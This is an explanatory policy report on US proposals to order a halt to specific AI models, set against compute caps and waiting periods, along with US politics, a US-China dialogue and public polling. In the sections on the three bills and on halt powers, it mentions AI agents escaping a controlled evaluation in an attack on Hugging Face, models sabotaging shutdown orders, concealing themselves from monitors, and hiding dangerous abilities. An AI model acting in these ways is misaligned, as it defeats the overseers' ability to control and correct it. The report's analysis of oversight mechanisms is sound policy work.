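Anthropic's six-week delay could lead to only a very small jump in AI progress when it ended. At the same growth rates, effective compute rises by about a third in that time. Amodei's waiting period would also have a small effect, since researchers would carry on with older models. A long ban on automated research could lead to a larger jump if people kept building better models by hand, because companies could put thousands of highly capable agents to work on research as soon as the ban ended.

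### Who could order a halt

Three American proposals would let the government stop a particular model.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge in Washington |
| Grounds | Present or impending risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | A listed incident has already occurred | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
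| What could stop | Development, release and internal use | Operation and user access | Release or use |
| When a court is involved | After the order, if the company challenges it | After the order, if the company challenges it | Before the model has to stop |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would allow an order only for dangers that involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, an attack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A licensed evaluator who found such a danger would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

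The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

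The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. The sponsors' announcement describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) allows orders only after an incident. Unintended behaviour counts as an incident if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Sabotage of a shutdown order, concealment from a monitoring system and loss of control count even if they cause no damage.

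A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day.

The bill lists actions for models that are already running, such as ending user access or shutting a system down, so the department would have a weaker legal basis for stopping a training run. The bill also covers only companies that offer their systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so it might not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

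Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to convince a judge before suspending a model, and would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The developer could pay them as long as this did not affect their independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Amodei's principles of 30 November would go further than the draft by also letting regulators block training.

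The attack on Hugging Face would have been a difficult case under all three. It caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the Commerce Department would have had to show that the same models could soon do something much worse. The Kill Switch Act sets no minimum damage for a loss of control, but it excludes events during structured testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could have claimed this exclusion because the attack began in an evaluation, though the government could have replied that the agents had left the controlled environment. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have been too slow to stop the three-day attack, but a later order could have kept the models from running again.

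### Stopping one danger or limiting everyone

A halt order requires evidence about a particular model or incident, while a compute cap or waiting period applies to every covered developer before such evidence exists. Halt powers therefore burden developers much less when models are safe. But they depend on tests and incident reports, which caps and waiting periods are meant to make less important. If a model hid a dangerous ability, officials might have no grounds to act until it used that ability.

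The Commerce Secretary could not easily use the FRONTIER Act to create a lasting cap. Stopping one company for a year would require a provisional order and four final orders, and each final order would need its own finding of imminent danger. The Secretary would have to repeat this process for every other developer. The Act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it might prevent another use of export controls like the one in June.

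The two approaches could work together. A waiting period would give evaluators time to look for evidence, and a halt order would let the government act on what they found. Amodei's November principles combine them in this way. Someone who believes the first serious loss of control could be irreversible would still want a standing limit, because a halt order might come too late.

### The politics in December 2026

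Trump opposes binding limits. In September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and said the only safeguard the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he sees AI mainly as a contest with China that light regulation will help America win. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

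His administration prefers the voluntary White House Accord. On 3 December officials met its six signatories and announced dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have a board committee review their compliance. None of these steps would limit training or automated research.

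The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Wiblin, a podcast host who favours slowing AI down, says Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In practice, most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that enough members would vote for rules strict enough to slow development.

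He thinks measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches have a better chance. Congress could also attach AI rules to bills that are hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and question company staff under oath. Wiblin expects real limits would need another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack. O'Reilly, by contrast, told an interviewer around the start of December that he would personally be surprised if Trump vetoed AI regulation. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the proposed superintelligence bans before January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

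In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November.

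Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. He planned to continue the talks in Shenzhen around Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. His stated aims did not include a limit on training or automated research. A warning channel may still be a useful start. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their strategic nuclear weapons.

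Americans are much more worried about AI than President Trump is. In a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten said maintaining human control over AI should be an important priority for the government, and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. The survey ran from 24 to 28 September, soon after several leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Wiblin cites similar findings: 67 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

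Polls also find large majorities in favour of AI safety policies, but the wording of the questions matters. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut down powerful systems. A person could agree with either idea and still oppose a ban on large training runs, particularly if the question mentioned China or delayed medical treatments.
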